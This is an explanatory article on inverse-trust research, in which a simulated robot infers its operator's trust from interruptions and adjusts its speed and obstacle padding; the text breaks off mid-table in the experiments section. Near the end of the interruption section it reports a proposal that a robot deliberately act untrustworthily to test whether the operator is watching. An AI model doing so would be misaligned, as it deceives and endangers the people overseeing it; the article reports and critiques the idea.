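# Inverse trust: how an autonomous agent can estimate how far its human teammates trust it, and adapt its behaviour

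## What is inverse trust, and why would an agent estimate it?

Inverse trust is an autonomous agent's estimate of how far a person trusts it. The agent is typically a robot or the software that controls one, and the person is usually its operator, a human teammate who gives it commands and can order it to stop. Computer scientists who study trust have mostly looked at how agents should rate the trustworthiness of other agents. Michael Floyd and Michael Drinkwater of Knexus Research Corporation and David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory studied inverse trust instead, in a series of papers that began in 2014. Their simulated robot treated its operator's interruptions as a sign of lost trust, and changed the way it drove until the operator let it work.

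Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha's early papers use the example of a robot ordered to travel between two places in a city. One operator wants it to get there fast and does not much care how close it comes to obstacles. Another wants it to go slowly and keep well clear of them. In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014), they point out that driving in a way that earns the hurried operator's trust will lose the cautious operator's. Knowing which operator is in charge is not enough either, because preferences also change with the situation. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (2014), they add that the hurried operator would probably want care if the robot were carrying hazardous material, and the cautious one would probably want speed in an emergency.

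From this they concluded that designers cannot program trustworthy behaviour into a robot beforehand. One of the two papers states this outright, while the other says only that it "may be impractical". The example supports the milder claim. A robot with two adjustable settings could come with a switch for "fast" and "careful", but the difficulty grows with the number of settings, tasks and people, because somebody has to foresee every combination. Saleh and colleagues had earlier asked experts to write rules for judging an operator's trust. Floyd and his co-authors objected that such rules may reflect the experts' views rather than the operator's, and that each task would need new ones.

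Undertrust, meaning less trust than the robot's ability warrants, can deprive a team of the benefits it took on the robot for. Robots bring sensors that people lack, go where people would be at risk, and free their teammates for other work. Operators who do not trust the robot may give it less to do than it could handle, supervise it needlessly, or leave it unused. The harm from needless supervision is easy to overlook. Operators delegate tasks to free up their attention, and supervising the robot uses that attention again. In a later paper, *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2015), Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha stress that a team can waste a robot through undertrust even when it needs the robot's abilities to reach its goals or reduce risk.

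These drawbacks are an assumption in the two 2014 papers, which contain no measurements of human teams, but other research supports it. *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review by John Lee and Katrina See, cites paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut their benefit. Human-factors researchers call this disuse. Its opposite is misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The 2014 papers address only disuse.

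### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that the agent will help achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. They place this attitude in a sequence from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about the automation lead to an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance is the operator's resulting behaviour towards the agent, such as delegating a task to it, monitoring it, interrupting it or taking over the controls.

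The widely cited definition by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) makes trust a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, uses a model in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Lee and See keep trust apart from intention and action because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect what people do. A researcher who equates trust with behaviour will mistake the effects of these factors for effects of trust.

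Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the agent. It is how far the agent deserves to be trusted, whatever anyone happens to think of it.

Suppose a robot is good at searching damaged buildings, and its operator knows this and trusts it. A wall begins to shift, and the operator looks through the doorway because explaining the search to the robot would take longer. The operator has not relied on the robot, even though it is trustworthy and trusted. At the next building, a second operator has a much worse robot and thinks poorly of it, but sends it in anyway because they are busy carrying a casualty. This operator relies on a robot that is neither trusted nor trustworthy. Lee and See describe the mechanism in the first example: people sometimes lack the time to engage automation that they trust and intend to use, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

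Both robots would be wrong if they inferred trust directly from their operators' behaviour. The good one would infer distrust from being left outside, and the bad one would infer trust from being sent in. This is the central weakness of any inverse trust estimate based on ordinary interaction, because the agent is trying to estimate an attitude but can observe only reliance.

### The reverse of computational trust

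Agents use ordinary computational trust to decide how much confidence to place in others. For example, a software agent choosing a partner for a task can score each candidate based on its own past dealings with them or reports from other agents. The agent knows the score because it computes it, though the score may predict the partner's behaviour poorly.

An inverse trust estimate is an agent's estimate of how much someone else trusts it. The operator judges the robot using evidence and standards that, as Floyd and colleagues note, the robot cannot observe. Even a robot with a perfectly accurate picture of its own driving could therefore misjudge what its operator thinks of it. A computational trust score helps an agent choose whom to depend on, whereas an inverse trust estimate helps it decide whether to change its own behaviour.

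Earlier researchers asked operators about their trust during a task or gave them questionnaires afterwards. Floyd and colleagues doubted that this would work when the operator has little time and attention to spare, as in a military operation, or when the next chance to ask may be far off, as in a search and rescue mission that lasts several days. They instead used what they call a "knowledge-poor" estimate. The robot notices that the operator has interrupted it, but isn't told what was wrong or what would be better.

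In 2012, Poornima Kaniarasu and colleagues estimated operators' trust in a robot in real time by counting how often they warned it about its behaviour and how often they took manual control. The estimates agreed closely with the operators' answers to trust surveys. Neither Kaniarasu's group nor Saleh's used its measurements to change what the robot did. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha added that step in their 2014 papers, and called the whole task of estimating trust and then acting to raise it the "inverse trust problem".

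In these papers, a behaviour is one full setting of everything the robot can change about how it works, such as its speed and the distance it keeps from obstacles. A behaviour counts as "trustworthy" when a particular operator accepts it, so "acceptable to this operator" would be a more exact label. The robot infers acceptance from being allowed to finish its tasks. Nobody checks whether the behaviour is safe or competent by an independent standard. One simulated operator wants speed whether or not the robot hits things, so a fast setting that leads to collisions can count as trustworthy for that operator.

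If a behaviour is trustworthy because the operator accepts it, the operator can hardly trust the robot too much, since there is nothing to be mistaken about. Yet the same authors list overtrust among their topics for future work, and describe it as an operator leaving the robot to act on its own while it performs poorly. Poor performance must therefore mean something other than behaviour the operator rejects.

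### Who did the work, and for whom

The Naval Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research supported the research, which has a military setting. The simulated robot is an unmanned ground vehicle that takes orders in a mock-up of a town. The first results appeared in 2014 at a workshop on artificial intelligence and robotics, at a computational science conference in Portugal, and in *How Much Do You Trust Me?* (2014), by Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, which the group later cited as the source of the metric. The same three researchers then wrote a book chapter, *Learning Trustworthy Behaviors Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (2016). Floyd and Aha afterwards expanded a conference paper on making the robot's adaptations transparent into a journal article.

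The group's own summary of this work is more modest than its paper titles. It appears in a chapter on goal reasoning by Benjamin Johnson, Floyd, Aha and two others in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018), which Hussein Abbass, Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid edited for the Australian defence science establishment. Goal-reasoning agents can revise their goals as well as their plans. They need more trust than most agents because their teammates must have confidence in the goals they choose as well as in how well they pursue them. The chapter discusses inverse trust near the end, under future topics. Johnson and his colleagues describe the evidence as "preliminary studies in limited simulations" and say that they had tried the method only on agents with fixed goals and had not yet built it into a goal-reasoning agent.

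They claim that the method puts the agent in charge of maintaining trust, and that engineers no longer have to work out behaviours that would suit every teammate in every environment. The second claim repeats the argument from the two city operators. The first goes further, because it makes a person's attitude something the machine manages.

### The Delft formalisation

A group at Delft University of Technology later gave the idea a more general form. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, treat trust as a belief about trustworthiness. Write h for the human, a for the agent, TWₐ(h) for the agent's trustworthiness towards that human, and B for a belief, with a subscript for whoever holds it. The human's trust in the agent is then

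Bₕ(TWₐ(h)),

and the agent's estimate of that trust is a belief about a belief:

Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))).

The second expression is inverse trust in symbols, and the Delft authors cite Floyd's papers. They go on to state what a well-functioning team would look like:

Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))) ≡ Bₕ(TWₐ(h)) ≡ TWₐ(h).

The left-hand equivalence holds when the agent reads the human correctly, and the right-hand one when the human judges the agent correctly. Either can fail alone. A robot might correctly estimate that its operator trusts it less than it deserves, or the operator might judge the robot correctly while the robot mistakes a change of plan for disapproval. The difference is hard to state in the 2014 vocabulary, which uses the operator's acceptance for both the middle term and the last.

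The Delft account does keep something of the earlier usage. It treats trustworthiness as a property of the agent that varies with the person it is working with, which is why h appears in TWₐ(h). It varies because two of its three components, all taken from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, depend on that person. Ability is skill in some domain and depends on the agent alone. Benevolence is goodwill towards the particular person, apart from any gain to the agent. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable, which the Delft group interpret as the degree to which human and agent rank their values alike.

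Their running example is a car that a human normally drives on the agent's instructions, with the agent taking over when it recognises danger. The human may be sure that the agent can steer but still wonder about its priorities, such as whether it would stop at an accident and call the emergency services. This is a doubt about the agent's integrity, which better braking would not remove. An agent that only counted interruptions could not distinguish it from a doubt about ability. Floyd and his colleagues had limited their estimate to the robot's performance because earlier studies had found performance to be the strongest influence on trust in robots.

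The car example gives a reason to estimate trust that the city robot example does not. An agent that gives instructions has to predict whether the human will follow them, and a human who distrusts the agent may not. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore use the agent's estimate of the human's trust when modelling the agent's own trust in the human. They model the agent's trust as a weighted sum of its beliefs about the human's ability, benevolence and integrity, and suggest that a human who trusts the agent shows some benevolence towards it by doing so. That suggestion is debatable, since people can trust a machine without wishing it good or ill, but the agent needs to predict compliance even if the suggestion is wrong.

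This is not yet a method. The paper reports no experiment and leaves aside how an agent would form these beliefs from what it observes. It identifies only one computational model of benevolence in the literature, and that model cannot produce a value until the two parties have interacted at least twice.

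## How does an agent infer trust from interruptions and completed tasks?

The Delft notation includes a term for the agent's belief about the operator's trust but no method for estimating it. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha's robot estimates trust with a score that rises with each command it completes and falls with each interruption. When the score falls far enough, the robot changes how it works. The researchers adapted the idea from a measure another group published in 2012, and decided against a method from the same year that relied on expert-written rules.

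### Two earlier measures

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), looked for signs of lost trust that a robot could detect without a questionnaire. They used data from an experiment that Desai, Medvedev and colleagues described in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012). People drove a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could switch between letting the robot steer itself and sharing control with it, and the researchers made the self-steering less reliable on some stretches.

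Floyd and his co-authors took the warnings to be addressed to the robot, but in the original experiment they went to the participants. After each wrong turn, an audio message told participants the number of wrong turns so far and the resulting penalties. Kaniarasu and colleagues also worked from completed runs, so they proposed real-time measures but had not yet used them in real time. They tested two measures: the number of warnings a participant heard before switching mode, and the time between the latest warning and the switch.

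The agreement with trust surveys was also weaker than Floyd's group suggests. Among participants who switched after a warning, more warnings went with less reported trust at the end of the run, but the correlation was −0.40, so the number of warnings accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the survey scores.

However, the same participants spent more of the run in full autonomy when they heard more warnings, with a correlation of +0.42. The researchers guess that people facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and settled for whichever mode was easier. A robot that inferred trust from time spent in autonomous mode would have ranked these people in roughly the reverse order of their trust.

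Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only for drops in trust, and their measures could not detect gains. They later added direct feedback from the operator, which could show gains but required someone to ask for it. Floyd's group wanted to measure both gains and drops without asking the operator.

Saleh, Karray and Morckos (2012), in *Modelling of robot attention demand in human-robot interaction*, had a different purpose. They wanted to know how much of an operator's time a robot really takes up. Distrust adds to that time, because the operator goes on watching. The fuller account is a doctoral thesis in which Abou Saleh (2012), in *A Novel Approach for Performance Assessment of Human-Robotic Interaction*, defines

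attention demand = direct interaction time + neglect tolerance × (1 − trust).

Neglect tolerance is roughly how long the robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Trust runs from 0, where the operator watches the robot for all of that time, to 1, where they don't need to watch it at all.

Abou Saleh wrote 135 if-then rules to calculate the trust term. Each rule starts from one of five levels of trust and a low, medium or high rating for each of the robot's faults, its productivity, and its awareness of itself, the task and the operator. It then gives the next level of trust. For example, when trust is very low and all three ratings are low, trust stays very low. If awareness is high instead, trust rises one level. Another 63 rules derive the three ratings from simpler ones, such as how often faults occur and how well the robot recovers. The rules use fuzzy logic, so trust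 can be partly "low" and partly "medium" at once, and the model averages the levels into a single number.

Floyd's group objects that such rules reflect the experts' views. This is only partly fair, because Saleh and colleagues adjusted the rules to fit feedback they recorded from users, although this still depended on asking people. Another problem, which Floyd's group does not mention, is that none of the inputs is anything the operator does. Two operators who watch the same run will therefore get the same trust estimate unless somebody adjusts the rules for each of them. In the city example, that estimate would be wrong for either the hurried operator or the cautious one.

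### Why performance?

Floyd's group assumes that an operator interrupts the robot because of how it is performing. The main support for focusing on performance is *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which pooled the results of earlier studies. It found a correlation of 0.34 between trust and the robot's performance, which includes its reliability and failure rate. The correlation was 0.03 for the robot's other attributes, such as its personality or likeness to a human, 0.09 for characteristics of the person and 0.11 for the environment. In experiments that deliberately varied performance, trust differed by about 0.7 standard deviations.

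The correlation for performance comes from only five studies, and the experimental effect from two. Hancock and colleagues warn that the weak result for human characteristics may only show how little research there was on them. A later meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found significant influences in the human, robot and context categories. In the slalom experiment by Desai and colleagues, participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is awkward for Floyd's group, because the measure they adapted was based on data from that experiment.

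Performance still seems a reasonable place to start. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* recommends work on performance especially when users are unsure how reliable a robot will be, which describes an operator with a new robot fairly well.

But inferring trust from interruptions requires trust to be linked to interruptions as well as to performance, and the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues did not test for a link to interruptions. In nearly all the studies it covers, people reported their trust once, after the interaction. Hancock and colleagues do cite work from 2006 in which people who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner, but they also caution that people's reported trust in a robot does not always match what they do with it.

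### The running score

Suppose the robot adopts a behaviour at time A, and by time B the operator has given it n commands. Floyd and colleagues define the trust value for that period as

Trust = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

Here cᵢ is +1 if the robot completed the ith command and −1 if the operator interrupted it, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. In their workshop paper, Floyd and colleagues also give −1 to any command the robot fails to complete.

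The weights reflect that some events matter more than others. Both papers give the example that interrupting the robot for slowness should probably count for less than interrupting it for injuring someone. Neither paper gives a rule for setting the weights, and the robot would have to work out for itself that it had been slow or had hit something.

The upper limit of 1 also makes the score slow to react to a serious failure. An injury can lower the score by at most one point, and a completed command of full weight restores that point. With a rejection threshold of −5, a robot that injured someone on its first task would start the next one without changing its behaviour.

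The score resets to zero whenever the robot changes its behaviour, so that a new behaviour isn't judged on the results of an old one. People are unlikely to reset their trust this way, and an operator who has just stopped the robot five times will probably be somewhat suspicious of its next attempt. Abou Saleh's rules allow for this by making the next level of trust depend on the last, whereas Floyd's formula discards the history. The two papers present the score as an indication of whether trust is rising, falling or holding steady, not as a measure of how much trust there is.

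The robot compares the score with two thresholds, +5 and −5 in the experiments. If the score reaches +5, the robot concludes that the behaviour is trustworthy and keeps it for that task; if it falls to −5, the robot concludes the opposite and searches for another behaviour. Between the thresholds it is still undecided, so it continues with the same behaviour and keeps updating the score. Floyd and colleagues chose these values to allow for some fluctuation in the score while still letting the robot decide quickly.

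Whether the robot accepts or drops a behaviour depends on the order of interruptions and completed commands as well as their number. For example, if every command has a weight of 1 and the operator interrupts the first three, the score falls to −3. If the robot then completes the next eight, the score rises to +5 and the robot accepts the behaviour after 11 commands. If the operator instead interrupts the first five, the score reaches −5 and the robot drops the behaviour before completing any commands. If the robot completes the first five, it accepts the behaviour immediately and doesn't count any later interruptions.

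### How strict is the test?

Neither 2014 paper includes this calculation, but it is short. If every weight is 1 and the operator interrupts each command with the same probability p, whatever has happened before, the score goes down by one with probability p and up by one with probability 1 − p. This is called a random walk.

Let h(s) be the chance that a score now standing at s will reach +5 before −5. After one more command the score will be s + 1 or s − 1, so

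h(s) = (1 − p) h(s + 1) + p h(s − 1),

with h(5) = 1 and h(−5) = 0. Rearranging this shows that each increase, from h(s) to h(s + 1), is r times the increase before it, where r = p/(1 − p). There are ten increases between −5 and +5, and together they add up to 1. The first five add up to h(0), which is the chance of acceptance for a robot starting from zero:

h(0) = (1 + r + … + r⁴) / (1 + r + … + r⁹) = 1 / (1 + r⁵).

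The average number of commands before a verdict is 5(2h(0) − 1)/(1 − 2p), or 25 when p is exactly one half.

| Share of commands the operator interrupts | Chance that the robot accepts the behaviour | Average number of commands before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 8 |
| 30% | 98.6% | 12 |
| 40% | 88% | 19 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 60% | 12% | 19 |

The test is lenient because, in effect, a behaviour passes if the operator lets the robot finish more often than not. An operator who stops the robot two times in every five is presumably not very happy with it, yet the robot will conclude 88% of the time that its behaviour is trustworthy and stop looking for a better one.

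Widening the thresholds to +10 and −10 would raise the robot's chance of accepting the same behaviour from 88% to 98%, because a longer count is better at detecting that completions outnumber interruptions. Raising only the upper threshold to +10 would lower the chance slightly, from 88% to 87%. Moving only the lower threshold, from −5 to −2, would make the test much stricter and lower the chance to 59%. With that change, the robot would still accept a behaviour about 99% of the time if the operator interrupts it one time in ten.

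Designers could also adjust the weights. If a completed command counted for 0.25 and an interruption for 1, the score would tend to rise only when the operator interrupted fewer than one command in five. But the robot would need at least 20 completed commands before it could accept any behaviour, and many operators would not want to wait that long.

The leniency probably mattered less in the group's simulations than it would in practice. The simulated operators interrupted 95% of the time over a fault they cared about and 5% over one they did not, so many behaviours would have been clearly good or bad. A real operator may tolerate a fault one day and object to it the next, which would bring p closer to the middle of the table.

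### Other causes of interruptions and silence

An operator may stop a robot because they want it to do something else, not because they distrust it. Both papers acknowledge this and assume it is rare. The test's leniency helps when it does happen. If an operator is content with the robot's driving but redirects it on one command in five for unrelated reasons, the robot will still accept the behaviour 99.9% of the time.

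But changes of plan may well come in bursts, and the calculation assumes they don't. The workshop paper's example of an unexpected change of goal is a threat appearing. A single threat could lead an operator to issue five new orders in quick succession, and the robot would give up a behaviour nobody had objected to. Plans probably change more often in military operations and search and rescue than in most other work. Floyd and colleagues propose, as future work, that the robot reason about the operator's current goals. It could then respond to a change of plan by adopting the new goal instead of concluding that it had been untrustworthy.

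In the runs that Kaniarasu and colleagues examined, participants switched the robot's control mode 400 times, and only 39 of these switches followed a warning about a wrong turn. Not every switch was an interruption, since participants could switch into autonomy as well as out of it, and some participants may have been reacting to mistakes they saw coming. Still, these figures make it doubtful that nearly every intervention is a response to what the robot has just done.

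Failures can mislead the robot too. If the operator sends it to a building behind a collapsed bridge, it will fail however it drives, but the failure still counts against its current behaviour in the formula. Enough such failures would make the robot try one alternative after another, none of which could help. Floyd and colleagues again assume that such tasks are rare. Their experiments could not test this assumption because every destination was reachable.

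The hardest of these assumptions to defend is that an operator who doesn't interrupt a command is satisfied. The operator may not have been watching. The more delegation frees the operator's attention, the less the robot can learn from the absence of interruptions. Sometimes that absence does reflect trust, since Hancock and colleagues note that people who trust a robot a great deal may ignore it for long periods, but the robot cannot tell this from distraction.

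Suppose an operator would object to every run, but watches only two in five and interrupts each one they watch. For the robot, p is then 0.4, and the formula for h(0) implies that it will accept the behaviour 88% of the time.

Bad performance may make operators slower to react. In the slalom data, participants who had heard more warnings took longer to respond to the latest one, and Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people start to ignore repeated alarms. If people also grow used to a robot's faults, they could interrupt it less often while the faults continue, and its trust score would rise.

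Neither paper corrects the score for inattention. Floyd and colleagues come closest in a remark about overtrust. They suggest that a robot could keep testing a behaviour after accepting it, by occasionally doing something untrustworthy on purpose and telling the operator if nobody stopped it.

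## How does the agent find a behaviour the operator accepts?

When the trust score falls to −5, the robot must replace its behaviour without knowing what the operator disliked about it. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha's original method searches outwards from the rejected behaviour that lasted longest. Later in 2014 they added a memory of earlier searches, so the robot could first try a behaviour that had ended a similar search.

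### Behaviours as lists of settings

Floyd and colleagues write a behaviour as

B = ⟨c₁, c₂, …, cₘ⟩,

where each c is the current value of one thing the robot can change. The value may be a number, such as a speed, or a choice, such as which path-planning algorithm or which map to use. Designers decide beforehand what values each setting can take, so the robot only chooses among behaviours that somebody has already made available.

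The robot in the experiments has two settings. Its speed ranges from 0.5 to 10 metres per second in steps of 0.5, and its padding, the distance it tries to keep from obstacles, ranges from 0.1 to 2 metres in steps of 0.1. Each setting has 20 possible values, which gives 400 behaviours, and the robot starts each search with a randomly chosen one.

Trying all 400 behaviours would be impractical. The robot needs at least five interrupted or failed commands to reject one, so rejecting them all would take at least 2,000 commands. A third setting with 20 values would raise the number of behaviours to 8,000, and a fourth to 160,000.

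### Searching from the behaviour that lasted longest

After each rejection, the robot does the following:

1. It records the rejected behaviour along with t, the time the score took to reach −5.
2. It looks through everything this operator has rejected and picks the behaviour with the largest t.
3. From there it makes a random walk to a behaviour that it has not yet tried and that requires as few changes as possible.
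4. It adopts that behaviour and starts a new score from zero.

Floyd and colleagues assume that the values of each setting come in a fixed order, which suggests a "change" means one step up or down in one setting. On that reading, a robot driving at 3 m/s with 0.5 m of padding has four nearest alternatives: 2.5 or 3.5 m/s with the same padding, or 0.4 or 0.6 m of padding at the same speed. If the operator has already rejected all four, the robot considers behaviours two steps away.

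Although the search is called a "random walk", it is guided by t, the time a behaviour lasts before the operator rejects it. If the new behaviour has a larger t than all the earlier ones, the robot continues from there. Otherwise it returns to the behaviour with the largest t and tries another neighbour. Computer scientists call this kind of search hill climbing. If the operator rejects every possible behaviour, the robot goes back to the one with the largest t and stops adapting.

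### Does a slower rejection mean a better behaviour?

The search depends on the assumption that a behaviour is better if the operator took longer to reject it. Floyd and colleagues reason that such a behaviour probably did some things the operator liked, or did the wrong things less often.

The random-walk calculation for the trust score partly supports this. As the share of interrupted commands falls from 100% towards 50%, the average number of commands before a rejection grows, slowly at first and then faster. The rejection time is therefore most informative about behaviours that come close to passing. It is also noisy, because the robot tries each behaviour only once. A behaviour that the operator interrupts 60% of the time still has about an 8% chance of being rejected after five commands, the minimum.

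The simulated operators give the search less information than these averages suggest. The hurried one expects the robot to arrive within 15 seconds and is equally likely to interrupt any late run, no matter how late. A robot at 3 m/s that just misses the limit will therefore last for as many commands, on average, as one at 0.5 m/s that misses it badly. Over that range of speeds, the robot cannot use t to work out whether to speed up or slow down. A human operator who became more likely to interrupt as the delay grew would give it more information.

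Neither paper specifies whether the robot measures t in commands or in seconds. If it uses seconds, the assumption can favour the wrong behaviour. For example, an operator on a 50-metre route might stop late runs at exactly 15 seconds. The run would take 100 seconds at 0.5 m/s and about 17 seconds at 3 m/s, so both are late. Five interruptions in a row give t = 75 seconds at either speed. But if the operator lets one late run finish, the robot needs six interruptions to reach −5, and t is 190 seconds at the slower speed and about 107 at the faster one. The search would then continue from the slower behaviour, although this operator wants speed.

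Good behaviours are also not always close to nearly good ones. In experiments by Floyd and colleagues, the hurried operator accepted no behaviour with 0.9 m of padding, even though 0.8 m and 1.0 m could both work. At 0.9 m the route passed through a narrow gap between two objects, and the robot lost too much time getting through it. At 0.8 m it had enough room, and at 1.0 m it took a slightly longer but easier route. A robot that starts at 0.9 m can therefore try many speeds without success when it only needs to change the padding. Similarly, with 0.4 m of padding, the cautious operator accepted speeds below 5.5 m/s and above 8.5 m/s but none in between.

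These irregularities make the search harder, but they are also a reason to search rather than rely on a fixed rule. A rule such as "cautious operators accept any padding of at least 0.4 m" would have misclassified some of these behaviours.

### Reusing earlier searches

A robot that searches this way starts from nothing with every operator. Floyd and colleagues therefore added case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past problem and reusing its solution. The problem here is the list of behaviours an operator has rejected, with their times, and the solution is the behaviour that operator finally accepted. A stored case is

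C = ⟨{(B₁, t₁), …, (Bₙ, tₙ)}, B_final⟩.

The idea is that an operator who rejects similar behaviours in similar times may accept the same behaviour in the end.

After each rejection, the robot compares its current search with its stored cases, skipping any whose final behaviour the current operator has already rejected. It then adopts the final behaviour of the most similar case. If no cases are left, or none resembles the current search at all, it falls back on the random walk.

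Comparing two searches is awkward because their lists may differ in length and have few behaviours in common. For each behaviour on the present list, the robot finds the most similar one on the stored list. It measures the similarity of two behaviours by averaging over their settings:

sim(B, B′) = [sim(c₁, c′₁) + … + sim(cₘ, c′ₘ)] / m.

If the result is above 0.95, the two behaviours match, and the robot works out how similar their rejection times are. The score for the whole case is the average of these time similarities. Behaviours without a match do not affect the score, and a case with no matches scores zero.

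Floyd and colleagues do not give the formula for comparing speeds, paddings or times. A natural choice for speeds and paddings is 1 minus the difference divided by the range. Each setting has 19 steps between its lowest and highest value, so behaviours one step apart in one setting have a similarity of 1 − (1/19)/2, or 0.974. Behaviours two steps apart have a similarity of 0.947, just below the threshold. With this formula, a behaviour matches only itself and its four nearest neighbours. Cases from long searches are the easiest to match because they list more rejected behaviours.

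### An example with two stored cases

Suppose the robot measures time in commands and compares two times by dividing the shorter by the longer. It has two cases in memory:

| Case | Rejected behaviours | Accepted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m/s with 0.3 m padding, after 5 commands | 3.5 m/s with 0.3 m padding |
| B | 3.0 m/s with 0.3 m padding, after 7 commands; 3.5 m/s with 0.3 m padding, after 9 commands | 3.5 m/s with 0.4 m padding |

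A new operator rejects 2.5 m/s with 0.3 m of padding after 5 commands. That behaviour is one step away from 3.0 m/s with 0.3 m, which is on both lists. Case A scores 5/5 = 1 and Case B scores 5/7 = 0.71, so the robot tries Case A's behaviour, 3.5 m/s with 0.3 m. The operator rejects that too, after 7 commands.

The robot now skips Case A because the operator has rejected its solution. Two rejected behaviours match ones on Case B's list. The one at 2.5 m/s still contributes 5/7 = 0.71. The one at 3.5 m/s has an identical match and contributes 7/9 = 0.78. The average is 0.75, and the robot switches to 3.5 m/s with 0.4 m of padding.

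Without the rule about skipping, Case A would have had the highest score again, and the robot would have gone back to a behaviour the new operator had just rejected. Both of the operator's rejections are one step from the single behaviour on Case A's list, so the case would have scored 0.86, the average of 5/5 and 5/7.

If the operator accepts 3.5 m/s with 0.4 m, the robot stores nothing, because its existing cases were enough. It adds a case only when the search included a random walk. If the operator rejects this behaviour too, the robot has used both cases and makes a random walk from whichever of the three behaviours lasted longest.

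### What the robot learns, and what it misses

The storage rule keeps the memory small. Floyd and colleagues' robot collected between 18 and 33 cases over 500 searches with each type of operator. It also needed to try far fewer behaviours than a robot using only the random walk.

But the robot can also store mistakes, because the trust test occasionally passes a behaviour that the operator interrupts more than half the time. If the robot found that behaviour by a random walk, it would save the behaviour as a solution and might try it with later operators. When one of them rejects it, the robot stops using the saved case for the rest of that search but keeps it in memory.

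The similarity score also does not depend on the number of matches. One match with identical times scores 1, higher than ten matches that average 0.9. A single rejection time can therefore have a lot of influence, even though it may reflect chance more than the operator's preferences.

The robot learns which past search the present one resembles, but not why the operator objected. If it drives slowly and keeps hitting obstacles, the hurried operator interrupts because it is late and the cautious one because of the collisions. If both interrupt equally often, their rejection times, counted in commands, will be similar, and the robot cannot tell the two operators apart until it tries a behaviour that only one of them accepts.

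The robot also does not generalise from its cases. Even after dozens in which an operator rejected low speeds and accepted a higher one, it has no rule that such operators want speed. The cases leave out circumstances such as the robot's cargo. If the hurried operator loads hazardous material halfway through a search, the slow behaviours they now want may already be on the rejected list, and the robot will not try them again.

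Floyd and colleagues recognise that the random walk will become a serious problem when robots have more settings, because the robot still needs it whenever no case fits. They propose giving the robot some cases to start with, or a search that uses the type of interruption to choose which setting to change. For example, if the operator stops the robot when it is very close to an object, the robot could change its padding first. The robot would then take some account of why it was interrupted, but somebody would have to supply the connection between interruptions and settings, or the robot would have to learn it. The random walk has the advantage of needing no knowledge of the task.

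### Modelling the user's preferences instead

Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter took a different approach in 2002, which they called user-agent value alignment. Their agent tries to maximise a reward function, a formula that rates situations. They aimed to make this formula agree with the user's utility, meaning how good each situation is for the user.

Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, describe how designers would align an agent with its user. People and machines perceive the world differently, so the designers first give the agent features it can detect that stand in for the things the user cares about. They then run assessments to set the agent's reward for each situation it perceives equal to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation. The designers know before they deploy an agent aligned this way that it will do everything it can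 for the user.

For the city robot, designers would have to find out how many seconds of delay the operator would accept to avoid a collision, and whether that number changes when the cargo is hazardous. The robot could then rate a behaviour it had never tried, if it could predict the delay and the collisions, whereas Floyd's robot can only try the behaviour and wait for the operator's reaction.

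A reward function can also produce behaviour that nobody listed as an option. Shapiro and Gervasio report an experiment in which simulated cars learned to drive on a freeway with the same basic skills but different reward functions. The "safe" driver's function penalised only short times to impact with the cars ahead and behind. Of the four drivers compared, this one learned to keep the longest following distance and to depart furthest from its target speed, although its reward function included neither measure. The researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, so the experiment does not show how well anyone could measure a real user's utility.

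That measurement is the main drawback of value alignment. Shapiro and Gervasio say it is always possible in principle but can become a very large task if the designers lack good stand-in features. Floyd's method avoids it, but the operator has to put up with unacceptable behaviours while the robot searches. The better method probably depends on how long the operator and the robot will work together. Someone who will depend on the robot for years may prefer to answer the questions first, but a long assessment makes little sense for an afternoon's use.

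## What did the simulations show?

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha first tested their method in 2014, on a simulated vehicle with three scripted operators. The vehicle found behaviours that each operator accepted, and it needed far fewer attempts when it could reuse earlier searches. But the task was easier than these results suggest, because nearly half of the available behaviours would have suited all three operators. A vehicle that picked behaviours at random would have done about as well as the one that reused earlier searches.

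### The movement experiment

Floyd and colleagues used eBotworks, Knexus's own simulator, to put a wheeled vehicle in a town with roads, houses, people, other vehicles, traffic cones and barriers. The simulator's software interprets the operator's commands, plans routes and drives the vehicle. Two runs with the same behaviour can turn out differently because the vehicle cannot predict exactly where a movement will leave it.

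In every run, the robot's task was to drive from a starting point to a goal. When the robot arrived, failed or was interrupted, the simulator returned it to the start and the operator gave another command. A trial was a series of runs that ended when the robot's trust score reached +5. Each operator controlled the robot for 500 trials, and the robot began each trial with a random speed and padding.

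The operators were short scripts. All three interrupted the robot if it failed to reach the goal, for example because it got stuck. They differed in how often they interrupted it for being late, which meant taking more than 15 seconds, and for hitting something:

| Operator | Chance of interrupting a late run | Chance of interrupting after a collision |
|---|---|---|
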